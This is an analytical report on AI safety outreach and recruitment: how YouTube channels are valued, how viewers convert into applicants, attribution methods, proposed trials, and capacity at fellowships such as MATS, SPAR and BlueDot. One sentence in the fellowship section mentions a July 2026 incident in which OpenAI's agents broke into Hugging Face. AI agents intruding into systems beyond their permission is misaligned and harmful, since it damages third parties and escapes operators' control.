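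Miles's audience weight of 12 rests partly on an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at Mox and a regular social event, which AI safety YouTubers they knew or liked. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Trazzi pointed out that this shows at most that people close to the field watch Miles, not that most of his viewers are close to the field. Abramovitch's better argument was that Miles draws many viewers from Computerphile, whose audience is full of young people who enjoy technical puzzles. He also noted that the trading firm Jane Street pays a great deal to advertise on small channels with similar audiences.

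Chen and Abramovitch said they were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a single QAVM, but corrections this large make it hard to be very confident in the rankings either.

### Whether the hundredth minute counts

Michael Dickens disputed the use of minutes watched as the unit. He suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so a formula that counts all minutes equally would favour long videos. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217 and AI in Context came second with 36. Miles had 7 and Rational Animations, which makes expensive animated explainers, had 5. A ranking by the geometric mean of views and minutes put AI in Context first and Trazzi fifth.

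Abramovitch asked in reply whether anyone had ever taken action because of a video of a minute or less. He agreed that value grows more slowly than minutes, but thought the difference too small to matter. One commenter tested this by asking whether he would prefer 100 million people to watch a two-minute introduction or 4 million to watch an hour. Abramovitch said he might prefer the short video, but was fairly sure he would choose the long one if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. This implies that he values an hour at roughly 17 to 25 two-minute views. His formula values it at 30, so by his own judgement it somewhat overrates the longer video.

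Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, suggested looking at what advertisers pay, since they have a reason to care whether viewers do anything afterwards. He said YouTube ads bring in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video, and short videos earn between a tenth and a hundredth as much per view. A 30-minute video is 60 times as long as a 30-second one, so these prices are broadly consistent with valuing each minute of viewing equally. They are the best evidence in the discussion that does not depend on intuition, although persuading viewers to buy a product is not much like persuading them to change careers.

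Ten hours of watching count the same in either unit, whether they came from ten people or from one enthusiast. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, adding up the channels' audiences counts many people several times, and some of the money buys more hours with people who already agree.

### Average and marginal cost

A channel's cost of 11 cents per hour is an average, the total spent divided by the total hours, so another $100,000 would not necessarily buy 900,000 more hours. A funder deciding whether to give more needs the marginal cost, which is what the additional hours would cost. Abramovitch acknowledges that he calculated averages and that funders should think at the margin.

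An additional hour can cost far more or less than the average. If 80,000 Hours spent its next $160,000 promoting the AI 2027 video at the usual price, it would pay about $7.50 for each additional hour, nearly 70 times the average. If it spent the money on another video, the price per hour would depend almost entirely on how many people watched. Messinger, writing when the channel had released only one long video, expected later ones to get more ordinary results. More money might not produce many more videos, because the team's main bottleneck is scriptwriting, and good scriptwriters who understand AI risk are hard to find.

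In 2025, 80,000 Hours cut some advertisements and sponsored segments because they brought in too few promising people for the price. The decision is useful evidence about marginal marketing spending. On average, those advertisements and segments had met or exceeded the organisation's expectations, and they did buy attention. After the cut, 80,000 Hours reported slower newsletter growth and fewer website visits. A funder looking only at engagement hours would have had little reason to make that cut.

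A new channel's early spending also pays for equipment, practice and an audience that may bring results later. The host of Doom Debates, a show about AI risk that did badly in every version of the ranking, objected that judging a project by its first year would have given Nvidia a low score too. Abramovitch refused to count expected growth, because every creator would claim to be about to grow. Dickens proposed a compromise that seems better than either position. It estimates the views of a channel's next video from the channel's record, and gives that record more weight when it contains many videos. Miles's next video would then be fairly predictable, and a channel with one huge success would get only part of the credit for it.

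### Watching is not acting

Even a perfect estimate of the marginal cost would only show how much it costs to get people to watch. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) argues that viewer minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. In May 2025, Siliconversations, a small channel, released a video about how quickly viewers could email their political representatives with a tool from ControlAI, an advocacy group. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI that got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails. He thinks Siliconversations did better because its entire video was about sending the email and the presenter pushed viewers relentlessly to do it.

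Trazzi suggests multiplying quality-adjusted views by the number of successful actions per view. The views cancel out, leaving a weighted count of actions. This is an improvement for a funder who wants emails, but it may be worse than counting minutes for one who wants recruits, since an email takes 17 seconds and a career change can take years. Trazzi acknowledges that judging everything by immediate action would be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step towards a much later change.

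Other readers of Abramovitch and Chen made the same complaint. One compared counting QAVMs to counting the bednets a charity has distributed instead of the malaria cases it has prevented. Counting bednets is reasonable when trials have shown how much malaria each net prevents, but no comparable study connects minutes of YouTube to careers in AI safety. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, had at least tried to measure beliefs. Its surveys found that on average 22% of people who saw its material came to think of AI as an existential risk and still thought so later. That is closer to an outcome than a minute of viewing is, but someone can come to believe that AI may kill everyone without changing what they do.

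80,000 Hours has the same gap in its own accounts. In 2025 it had not decided which metrics its video programme should prioritise. That December, a reader asked what the team was trying to achieve and how it would know if it had succeeded. The team replied that it had not yet found an end metric and did not know how much impact it was having. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but was not sure how. For its third video, it built a new landing page and tried harder to make the next steps clear.

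## How many of the people reached go on to apply

Nobody knows how many viewers of the AI 2027 video went on to apply for anything. The closest measure in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) is the number of people who subscribed. The AI 2027 video brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, one for every 45 views, and the MechaHitler video brought about 50,000, one for every 54. But subscribing takes one click, and many people who would watch another video would never fill in an application.

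Most of the evidence on the second premise therefore comes from surveys of people already in the field and from application forms.

### What people in the field remember

The 2023 survey in which a quarter of respondents named a university group followed a similar one that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran in 2020. Respondents were people at AI companies, people at technical, policy or field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team wanted to find out what its grants had achieved and what to think of capacity-building in general.

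Respondents named their four main influences without a list to choose from, so the answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity" as well as organisations. Staff sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal calls somewhat subjective.

In 2023, university groups and 80,000 Hours ranked above any single writer, and three in five respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

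Writing matters more than this ranking suggests, because Bergal's table gives each author a separate row. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the philosophers William MacAskill, Peter Singer and Toby Ord, the blogger Scott Alexander and the blog Cold Takes together have 106 mentions, compared with 82 for university groups. Some respondents must have named two or three of these, so fewer than 106 people mentioned them, and Singer is best known for writing about poverty and animals. Still, anyone can pick up a book or find a blog, so this writing is the closest thing in the survey to broad outreach. It seems to have recruited many people, though someone who finishes a long book on existential risk is probably more committed than someone who watches nine minutes of a video.

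The survey can't give a conversion rate, because it leaves out everybody who read the same books and did something else. The rate a funder wants is

share of people reached who enter = (share of entrants who came that way × number of entrants) ÷ number of people reached

and a survey of entrants only helps with the first term on the right. If 2% of a field of 1,000 people came because of a certain video, the video recruited 20 people. That is one viewer in 10,000 if 200,000 people watched it and one in 500,000 if ten million did. The survey answers would be identical.

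Even the first term is uncertain. People remember a week-long retreat better than a video they watched years earlier, and because the list has only four places, they may well leave out the video that first made them curious and name friends and mentors who came later. Adding the rows together would also count some careers more than once.

The choice of respondents also affects the answers. As an extreme example, *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers who had heard of effective altruism and had taken part in programmes run by an organisation called Leaf. Leaf was one of the most common places where they had first or mainly heard of effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's sample was much broader, but a funder looking for promising people will more easily think of those who have passed through programmes it pays for than of someone who watched YouTube, taught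 herself machine learning and now works in a government department.

Both surveys also predate the large video projects of 2025, and newer surveys cover other topics. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but the published answers are about what the programme did for them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24).

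### What application forms record

People fill in application forms earlier, while they still remember how they found the programme, and the forms include people whom the programme turns down. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) analysed the forms for a course on AI alignment that BlueDot ran that spring. About 51% of applicants, and 60% of those accepted, came through a recommendation. The 60% consists of 20% who came through the effective altruism community, 15% through 80,000 Hours, 20% through other referrals and 5% through five sources combined: MATS, the AI governance institute GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship, and the video channels Rational Animations and Rob Miles. The two channels therefore supplied at most 5% of the people accepted, and probably less.

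BlueDot accepted 15% of the Rational Animations viewers who applied, compared with 58% of applicants who came from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong. But the viewers it accepted were the most committed group on the course. Of these, 45% missed no more than one session, compared with 30% of all participants, and 9% dropped out, compared with an average of 17%. Some also produced projects that were high-quality by BlueDot's standard, meaning original and useful work on AI safety.

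Jones also found that the scores BlueDot gave to applications hardly predicted what people did later. Of those it had rated most highly, 28% rarely missed a session and 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 30% and 12% of everyone else. This doesn't fit very well with one possible explanation, that BlueDot had taken the best of a weak group.

BlueDot may also have rejected some viewers who were good candidates. It based most decisions on three open questions and nearly turned down some strong participants, mainly, Jones thinks, because they were vague about how they would have an impact. Regular readers of 80,000 Hours have had much more practice at answering that question than equally able people who have only seen a few animated videos about superintelligence. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and found that some had since entered AI safety or were seriously trying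 to.

LinkedIn advertisements did worse. BlueDot accepted only 14% of the applicants who came through them. A third of those accepted dropped out, and none submitted a high-quality project or earned a recommendation from the person leading their group. The numbers were small, though, and preliminary figures for the next round suggested that BlueDot was doing at least ten times better for each dollar spent on LinkedIn. A funder who saw only the March results might have given up on LinkedIn advertising when the main problem was the advertisements themselves.

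MATS tried something closer to broad outreach for its Summer 2023 cohort. It posted on Twitter and got shout-outs on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, expecting the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. While applications were still open, it reported that it had yet to see a massive influx from these sources. This is a little discouraging, because Miles's audience should be about as receptive as any on YouTube. But the report doesn't rule out a smaller increase, and that could be enough for a selective fellowship. Twenty extra applicants, two of them excellent, would have made the shout-outs worthwhile.

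The available information allows only a very crude estimate for Miles's videos as a whole. Of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch questioned, three said they work in AI safety because of Miles. If the same 6% held across a field of 1,000, he would have recruited 60 people. His own channel had about seven million views at the time, so that would be one recruit for every 120,000 views. This would be close to the optimistic case in the invented example that introduced the five premises, where one viewer in 100,000 got a job in the field.

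This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Abramovitch says his sample is skewed towards San Francisco and AI safety, and an unknown number of the people in it worked in other fields. The view count also leaves out Computerphile, and Miles's rate may not hold for a video aimed at a more general audience.

### First touch and last touch

All these figures depend on how an organisation decides what led a person to apply. Suppose Hannah's route to BlueDot had more steps than it first appeared. In 2024 she hears a podcast interview about AI risk and forgets most of it. In July 2025 she watches the AI 2027 video. That autumn a former colleague tells her he enjoyed BlueDot's course. In January she sees a LinkedIn advertisement reminding her that applications close on Sunday, clicks on it and applies.

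First-touch attribution credits the podcast, because it introduced Hannah to the subject, while last-touch attribution credits the advertisement, because it came immediately before her application. Neither method credits the video, although it may have been what made her care. If BlueDot asks Hannah where she heard about the course, she will probably mention her colleague, and BlueDot will count her as a referral.

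Video could therefore have a larger role than 5%, even though referrals make up a large share of BlueDot's figures. A friend's recommendation works best on someone who is already interested, and the form has no question about what interested them. But some applicants who credit a video may have got it from a friend.

The share of people credited to an organisation can depend heavily on the counting rule. In the 2024 EA Survey, which covers people involved in effective altruism, almost 16% of respondents had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents to the same survey said it was important for their getting involved, and 34% listed it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. The rule can also change how sources rank. Leaf's teenagers most often first or mainly heard about effective altruism from Leaf, school or another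 programme called Non-Trivial. When the count included every source they mentioned at least briefly, Leaf and friends were the most common.

Applicants' own answers can also be hard to interpret. Many people told BlueDot they came from "LinkedIn", which could mean an advertisement or a friend's post. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot could attribute at least 32% of these applications to its standard paid advertising. The rest might effectively be referrals, or the tracking might have missed those applicants' clicks.

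Repeat applicants also make it harder to tell how many people apply because of outreach. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for the Summer 2026 cohort, or 26%, had applied before. Whatever first led them to apply may have happened years ago, and they may have reapplied simply because they were rejected the last time. An organisation that adds up application forms from several rounds will count the same person more than once.

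Giving each of Hannah's four influences a quarter of the credit seems fairer, and it would stop four funders from each claiming a whole recruit. But the equal split is an accounting convention and doesn't show whether she would have applied without the video.

### Jumps after a launch

Another method is to check whether total numbers jump after a book, a video or a news story, without tracking individual applicants. After 80,000 Hours published the second edition of its career guide in 2023, new newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher than in the month before, and weekly engagement time on the site rose by about 30% in the first six months. This suggests that a good book can prompt many people to take a small step, although 80,000 Hours was also advertising heavily during the same period, which may explain some of the increase. Signing up for a newsletter also takes much less commitment than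 applying for a fellowship.

After BlueDot improved its website in early 2024, its pages appeared in Google's search results 1,518% more often, but clicks rose by only 174%. Jones warns that BlueDot was also running more courses and that interest in AI safety was already growing, so the website improvements may not explain the whole increase, even in clicks.

The longest series of numbers comes from 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice by video call or phone to people who apply for it.

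| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits (millions) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Visits per application | 3,797 | 1,293 | 810 | 754 | 700 |

The bottom row fell by more than four-fifths, so applications were not a fixed fraction of the audience. In 2021, visits dropped by nearly a fifth while applications more than doubled. Something other than audience size was driving applications, perhaps how prominently the site invited people to apply or who was visiting it. This should encourage anyone with a large audience and few applicants, because it suggests that the application rate can change a great deal. It also means that a rate from one year or one organisation can't reliably predict how many applications a new video's views will produce.

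People rarely act even when they are already looking for a job. Visitors to 80,000 Hours' job board clicked on vacancies 961,519 times in 2024, and the organisation knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity that way, one for every 6,800 clicks. It thinks its records may miss up to two-thirds of such cases, in which case there could be one for every 2,300 clicks or so. Many people click on dozens of vacancies, so the rate per person is higher. Still, viewers of a video about the end of the world are presumably much further from changing jobs than people browsing vacancies.

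### Clips, podcasts and calls to action

Drew Spartz decided not to make short clips for AI Species because he thinks people who make them have very little influence over their audiences. He says they struggle to sell products or get viewers to join an online community, let alone a protest. He expects a sponsor's message to sell more in a long video with a million views than in a short one with 100 million. He also says advertisers pay podcasters even more per view than they pay makers of long YouTube videos.

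People's accounts of their own careers offer some limited support for this. Besides the three who credited Miles, quite a few people at MATS and at AI safety organisations have told Trazzi that they discovered the field through his podcast, The Inside View. Viewers watch an average of 12% of his most popular episodes, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video. They still spend more time on a two-hour interview, since 12% of it is over 14 minutes and 40% of the shorter video is less than five.

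Trazzi defends clips as one of several exposures to an idea. He first heard about the AI 2027 scenario in a podcast interview, then read it, then watched Spartz's video about it and finally the one from 80,000 Hours, and he understood more each time. He doesn't think clips need to make anyone click a link. He expects the algorithm to show interested viewers more, and the curious ones to eventually find the courses and fellowships. This may be true, but it makes clips almost impossible to evaluate, because a viewer who will apply in two years can't be distinguished from one who has already forgotten the clip.

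A call to action (an explicit request that viewers do something) gives a funder something to count, such as the emails that Siliconversations' viewers sent to politicians. The right request is less obvious for recruitment. A reader who works at ACE, which evaluates charities that help animals, told Messinger that the request should depend on the goal. If the team wants public discussion, it could ask people to comment with their worries and questions, whereas a video meant to get people to contact their representatives might need different content from the start. The same reader said that animal advocates have made many documentaries and still have no clear evidence that these films are a cost-effective way to help animals.

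The AI 2027 video mentions 80,000 Hours' resources at the end. The average view covered 29% of the video, so at most about three in ten views could have reached the end. The true figure is certainly lower, because that limit assumes everyone who didn't finish left immediately. One commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* who reached the end enjoyed the video and noticed the resources, but was left with dread and felt that nothing could be done. The commenter thought the problem would be worse for YouTube's younger viewers. Mentioning a next step earlier would reach more people, though it might interrupt the story that keeps them watching.

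Whether viewers apply also depends on what they find after they click. Several participants told BlueDot that seeing the full curriculum had helped persuade them to apply. One had read most of the website, searched for BlueDot's name and found a Reddit thread praising the course before deciding.

### How a trial could measure conversion

Messinger's team already uses YouTube to test different titles and thumbnail images on different viewers, which helps it find the version that more people will watch. The team considers these tests crucial to its results. It could run a similar test on a landing page, inviting a random half of visitors to take a course and the other half to book a careers call. This would identify the better invitation, but it could not show how many people would have applied without the video, because everyone in the test would have seen it.

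Measuring how many applications a video causes requires a comparison group of people who don't see it, or who see it later. YouTube normally decides who sees a video, but a funder can choose where to promote it. The funder could choose 40 university towns, promote the video in 20 of them at random, and compare how many people from each group of towns apply to BlueDot over the next six months. BlueDot would only need to ask applicants where they live.

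If each town normally produces five applicants in that time, each group should produce about 100. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 14, so the promotion would have to add roughly 40 applicants for the trial to be likely to detect it. If the promotion reached a million people, the trial would easily detect an extra applicant for every 10,000 people reached, or 100 in total, but would probably miss one for every 100,000, or ten in total. Towns differ from one another more than this calculation assumes, so the funder should pair similar towns or use more of them.

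At Abramovitch's price of 3 cents for a 15-second view, reaching a million people once would cost $30,000, less than the direct costs of either of the first two AI in Context videos. Fifteen seconds may be too short to change anyone's plans, and longer views would cost more. People who see a promoted video may respond differently from those who find it on their own, but they are the right people to study if a funder is deciding whether to pay for promotion.

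The funder could then promote the video in the other 20 towns six months later. Staggering the campaign lets the funder compare each town's applications with its own at other times and with those of the other towns, so a news story that raises applications everywhere isn't mistaken for an effect of the video.

80,000 Hours could run a larger trial with its roughly half a million newsletter subscribers. It would send the next video to a random half of them, send the other half an ordinary issue, and count how many in each half later apply for advice. Suppose 10% of the first half watch the video and 2% of the second half find it anyway, and that 0.20% of the first half and 0.16% of the second apply. The email would have raised viewing by 8 percentage points and applications by 0.04 points, which is one extra application for every 200 extra viewers (0.5%). Newsletter subscribers are already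 interested in their careers, so the rate for strangers would almost certainly be lower.

Both trials would miss people who take years to act, as Ryan Kidd did after reading Yudkowsky's novel. The newsletter trial could count some of these people with little extra work if 80,000 Hours kept a record of who received which email and checked it against applications every year.

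## How many applicants fellowships and employers can take

Even if a trial traced a thousand extra applications to a video, somebody would still have to teach, supervise and eventually employ the applicants. Absorptive capacity, the room left for more suitable people, can be much smaller than the number of places on offer. A fellowship with 40 places and 40 good applicants has no room for more. Capacity can also differ between steps of the pipeline. An applicant might easily get into a course, narrowly miss a fellowship, and then find that almost nobody is hiring at their level.

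### Open courses and fixed places

Courses are the easiest part of the pipeline to expand. BlueDot's students meet in groups with a facilitator, so taking more of them mostly means recruiting facilitators and adding accounts to a website. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026* asked donors for $200,000 to $400,000 for each round of a course that would train 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 a student. People who don't want to wait for a place can run the curriculum themselves without permission, though BlueDot sets a higher bar for official groups, whose facilitators it pays (BlueDot Impact, 2026). BlueDot began as a few reading groups in 2021 and has trained 7,000 people in total, an average of about 1,400 a year. Its present intake is presumably higher.

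A place at MATS costs far more than one at BlueDot and takes up the time of a mentor who is hard to replace. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offers each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks that comes to about $30,000 before housing, meals, travel and staff, or 30 to 60 times what BlueDot planned to spend on a student. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so at that ratio 60 more fellows would need about 50 more mentors. A funder can pay for more computing at short notice, but researchers take years to develop the judgement to supervise a project.

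SPAR falls between the two. It needs a mentor for every project, but it is remote and part-time, so it doesn't need desks or bedrooms in Berkeley. Kairos, which runs it, has favoured programmes that can grow when public interest does. SPAR had 80 projects and 309 participants in autumn 2025, and offered more than 130 projects the following spring. For its latest round, Kairos (2026) expects to accept well over 500 people.

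Applications have grown faster than places. SPAR received 6,000 for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, so it will take about one applicant in twelve, or slightly more. Roman recommended SPAR as a first step for people who would have little chance at MATS, but most of them would now have little chance at SPAR either. Kairos reports that many of the extra applications are weaker, though the number of strong ones has also risen, more slowly. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent events, such as the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI safety funders did not pay for that publicity, which has already brought SPAR more applicants than it can take.

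AI companies now run fellowships too. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each working with the company's researchers for four months. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 but did not say how many people it would take. Constellation runs the *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme in Berkeley, whose page gives no cohort size but lists about 45 mentors. Several work at Redwood, Anthropic, OpenAI or the AI Futures Project, and all four organisations also supply mentors to MATS. A new fellowship therefore adds less capacity than it seems to if its mentors would otherwise have supervised somebody elsewhere.

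### Two thousand fellows

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Kairos and Constellation, 2026) projects 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 across 20 programmes, which it names. The projection partly extrapolates from data ending in late 2024, so it could be some way off.

SPAR probably accounts for a large share of the total. If its spring 2026 projects averaged as many participants as those of the previous autumn, SPAR took about 500 people in spring and will take at least as many in autumn. That would be at least 1,000 part-time places in a year, between two-fifths and half of the estimate. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would add about 360. The list also includes other part-time and remote programmes, so far fewer than 2,000 people do full-time research in an office with a mentor nearby.

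The estimate also counts places, and one person can fill several. Hannah did SPAR and then MATS. If both were in 2026, she would be counted twice among the 2,000 fellows, although the field would have gained only one new researcher.

### The Summer 2026 round at MATS

The most detailed figures for any fellowship come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the Summer 2026 round. MATS received 2,203 applications. A language model removed the 212 that clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and language models then graded the rest. The 804 applicants who got through this stage applied to particular mentors, who invited 519 of them to an interview or a work test and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

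Applicants could choose more than one research track, so the tracks in this table overlap.

| Track | Applied | Chose mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place | Offers as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
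| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

MATS made its largest cut, of 1,187 people, before any mentor had seen an application. It did this partly to leave few enough applications for mentors to review, so some of those people may have been good enough to be fellows. The waiting list is more informative, because a mentor had looked at everyone on it. It had one person for every two who received offers. Mentors may have ranked a few more people than they wanted in case somebody declined, but MATS could probably have filled at least some extra places without lowering its standard.

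MATS's grading probably works against many of the people a video would reach. For empirical research, half of an applicant's score comes from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. MATS multiplies the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience relates directly to the chosen projects, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. If two applicants get 3 for everything, but one has worked on language models and the other on insurance software, the first scores 3 overall and the second 2.4. The second could still reach the mentors, since first-time applicants who did so averaged 2.44, but a slightly weaker applicant might not. MATS does invite applications from technical people with no background in machine learning, so it evidently doesn't intend to exclude them.

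According to MATS, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants were about a quarter of the pool and nearly half of those ranked. They may have learned a lot between attempts, or perhaps only those who had come close applied again. Someone who first hears of AI safety through a video will be a first-time applicant. About 4% of first-time applicants got offers, assuming that two-thirds of those ranked did, the same share as for all ranked applicants.

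MATS has become far more selective, although not in every round. By its own account, it accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025. Excluding people who never finished applying raises the 2025 figure to about 7%. An applicant to the following winter's round had heard that MATS took 8% (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). MATS has now moved from two cohorts a year to three, which adds about 120 places annually if the new cohort is as large as the others.

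MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in Summer 2022 but only 27% for Winter 2026, so it has plenty of volunteers. It may not have enough whom it considers good enough, or it may lack the staff, space and money to support more of them. If a lack of resources is forcing MATS to turn away mentors it would like to have, a grant could add places within months.

### Low acceptance rates and empty places

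Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants yet take fewer people than they have room for, according to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had written about hiring over about three years. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows, the same estimate as Kairos and Constellation.

Both can be true if a fellowship will only take people above a certain standard. Let N be the number of applicants, q the share of them who meet the standard and C the number of places. The fellowship then admits

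the smaller of q × N and C

Suppose 1,500 people apply for 40 places at a fellowship and 2% of them meet the standard. The fellowship admits 30 people, rejects 1,470 and leaves ten places empty. Suitable applicants are its binding constraint, the scarce input that limits how fast it can grow. Another 1,500 applications would fill the empty places if the newcomers were as good as the first group. If only one newcomer in 500 met the standard, the acceptance rate would fall to 1.1% and the fellowship would look more crowded, even though seven places would still be empty.

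MATS, by contrast, made slightly more offers than it had places in Summer 2026 and had a waiting list. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an Effective Altruism Forum post updated in September 2026, starts from the view that fellowships, courses and projects get far more applicants than they can accept. That is plainly right about applicants in general, and it doesn't contradict Zurek, whose claim concerns the much smaller number who meet the standard.

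Zurek's claim that fellowships had empty places is hard to check. It rests on Zurek's own research, which was unpublished when the review appeared, and the review doesn't list which fellowships had places left or how many.

Places can also stay empty for reasons that better applicants wouldn't fix. A fellowship may have room with a mentor who works on hardware security but too many applicants for one who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Reviewers with thousands of applications and a few minutes for each will also miss good people, and Zurek notes that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. A programme that would rather leave a place empty than accept a bad fellow will then set a high bar and reject many people who would have done well. In that case, the cheapest way to fill the places is to choose better from the existing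 applicants.

Each programme's acceptance rate also understates an applicant's chance of getting a place somewhere, because many people apply to several programmes at once. The winter write-up recommended putting time into the MATS application because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers. If the same 2,000 people apply to ten fellowships with 60 places each, each fellowship accepts 3% of them, but together the fellowships have places for 600, or 30%.

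Better coordination could therefore create some capacity without new mentors. Zurek suggests that fellowships share details of promising applicants they have rejected, with the applicants' permission, and let those who nearly got in skip the first round elsewhere. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons for this purpose and testing it with a few organisations, including MATS. If some of the 63 people on the MATS waiting list would suit a fellowship with empty places, introducing them might cost almost nothing.

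### From fellowship to job

A fellowship place is useful to the field only if it leads to further work in it. According to Zurek, MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now have full-time jobs in AI safety. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined Anthropic, which would be around 70 people if the rate held for all 200.

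These figures describe selective, mostly in-person programmes whose alumni entered the field when fewer fellows were competing for jobs. Zurek doubts that the rate for all late-stage fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote ones. The rate for SPAR appears to be much lower. Kairos recently identified from its records around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, while SPAR alone had 309 participants in a single round. The count of 80 is probably too low, because Kairos used a strict definition of a core organisation and many participants are students who haven't started looking for work. But the true number would have to be many times higher to match the rate that MATS reports.

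The rate also probably can't stay at 80% for everyone. If 80% of 2,000 fellows took new jobs in the field, employers would have to create about 1,600 jobs in a year. 80,000 Hours counted just over a thousand people in the whole field in 2025. Kairos and Constellation put it at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred others, but even a field of that size would need to grow very quickly, and do so again the next year. Some of the 2,000 are doing a second fellowship or going back to university, so the demand for jobs is lower, but it could still easily exceed the supply.

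Employers say that supervision limits how many people they can hire. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly from technical organisations, about the people they needed. He presents the results as a synthesis of impressions, and his findings on policy rest on fewer interviews. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even if there is money to hire more. Employers respond by being extremely selective and looking for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost at once.

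If a team has one senior researcher who can supervise three juniors, a grant that would pay for ten leaves seven with nobody to check their work. If the first three stay and become good supervisors within three years, the team will have four supervisors and can take twelve juniors. Hiring beginners therefore creates capacity later, but each employer has a reason to leave the training to others, since a trained researcher can move to another organisation. Fellowships partly solve this because funders pay for the training and any employer can hire the people who complete it.

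Fellowships also help employers trust candidates they don't know. Teichman found that the strongest point in a candidate's favour is a recommendation from somebody who has worked with them directly and whose judgement the employer knows. Someone who comes to the field from YouTube has no such recommendation, however able they are, but three months with a respected mentor can provide one. Some employers, though, told Teichman that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people.

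A few employers had different limits. Some large organisations had enough supervisors to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts. At the leading AI companies, the people who build safety measures into products need years of software engineering experience, and the companies tend to fill those jobs with their own engineers. Hannah's years in Leeds might make her a better candidate for that work than a recent graduate, but she would be competing with people who already know the company's systems.

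### Jobs that are hard to fill

For jobs outside research, employers complain less about a shortage of supervisors and more about a shortage of qualified applicants. Kairos and Constellation report that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified people, while one for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the basic requirements. They think the field is limited mainly by a shortage of generalists. They attribute the shortage partly to the lack of a recognised sequence of programmes for generalists like the one for researchers. They estimate that the existing routes into field-building lead to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

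This evidence is mostly their own experience and anecdotes from organisations they know, and they published it while announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists that they run together. Some employers see a better pool of applicants. In another set of interviews, a hiring manager reported finding at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready to move forward immediately. The difference between 20 and five may arise because employers define "qualified" differently.

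Kairos and Constellation distinguish two kinds of operations work. Finance, law and human resources need professional expertise, and an organisation can usually hire an accountant who has never thought about AI risk. Programme management and talent work depend more on knowing the field, because a manager who doesn't understand the research can't tell which of many possible projects deserve attention. These roles are harder to fill, especially at senior level, where Zurek says most candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to hire the researchers it has money for.

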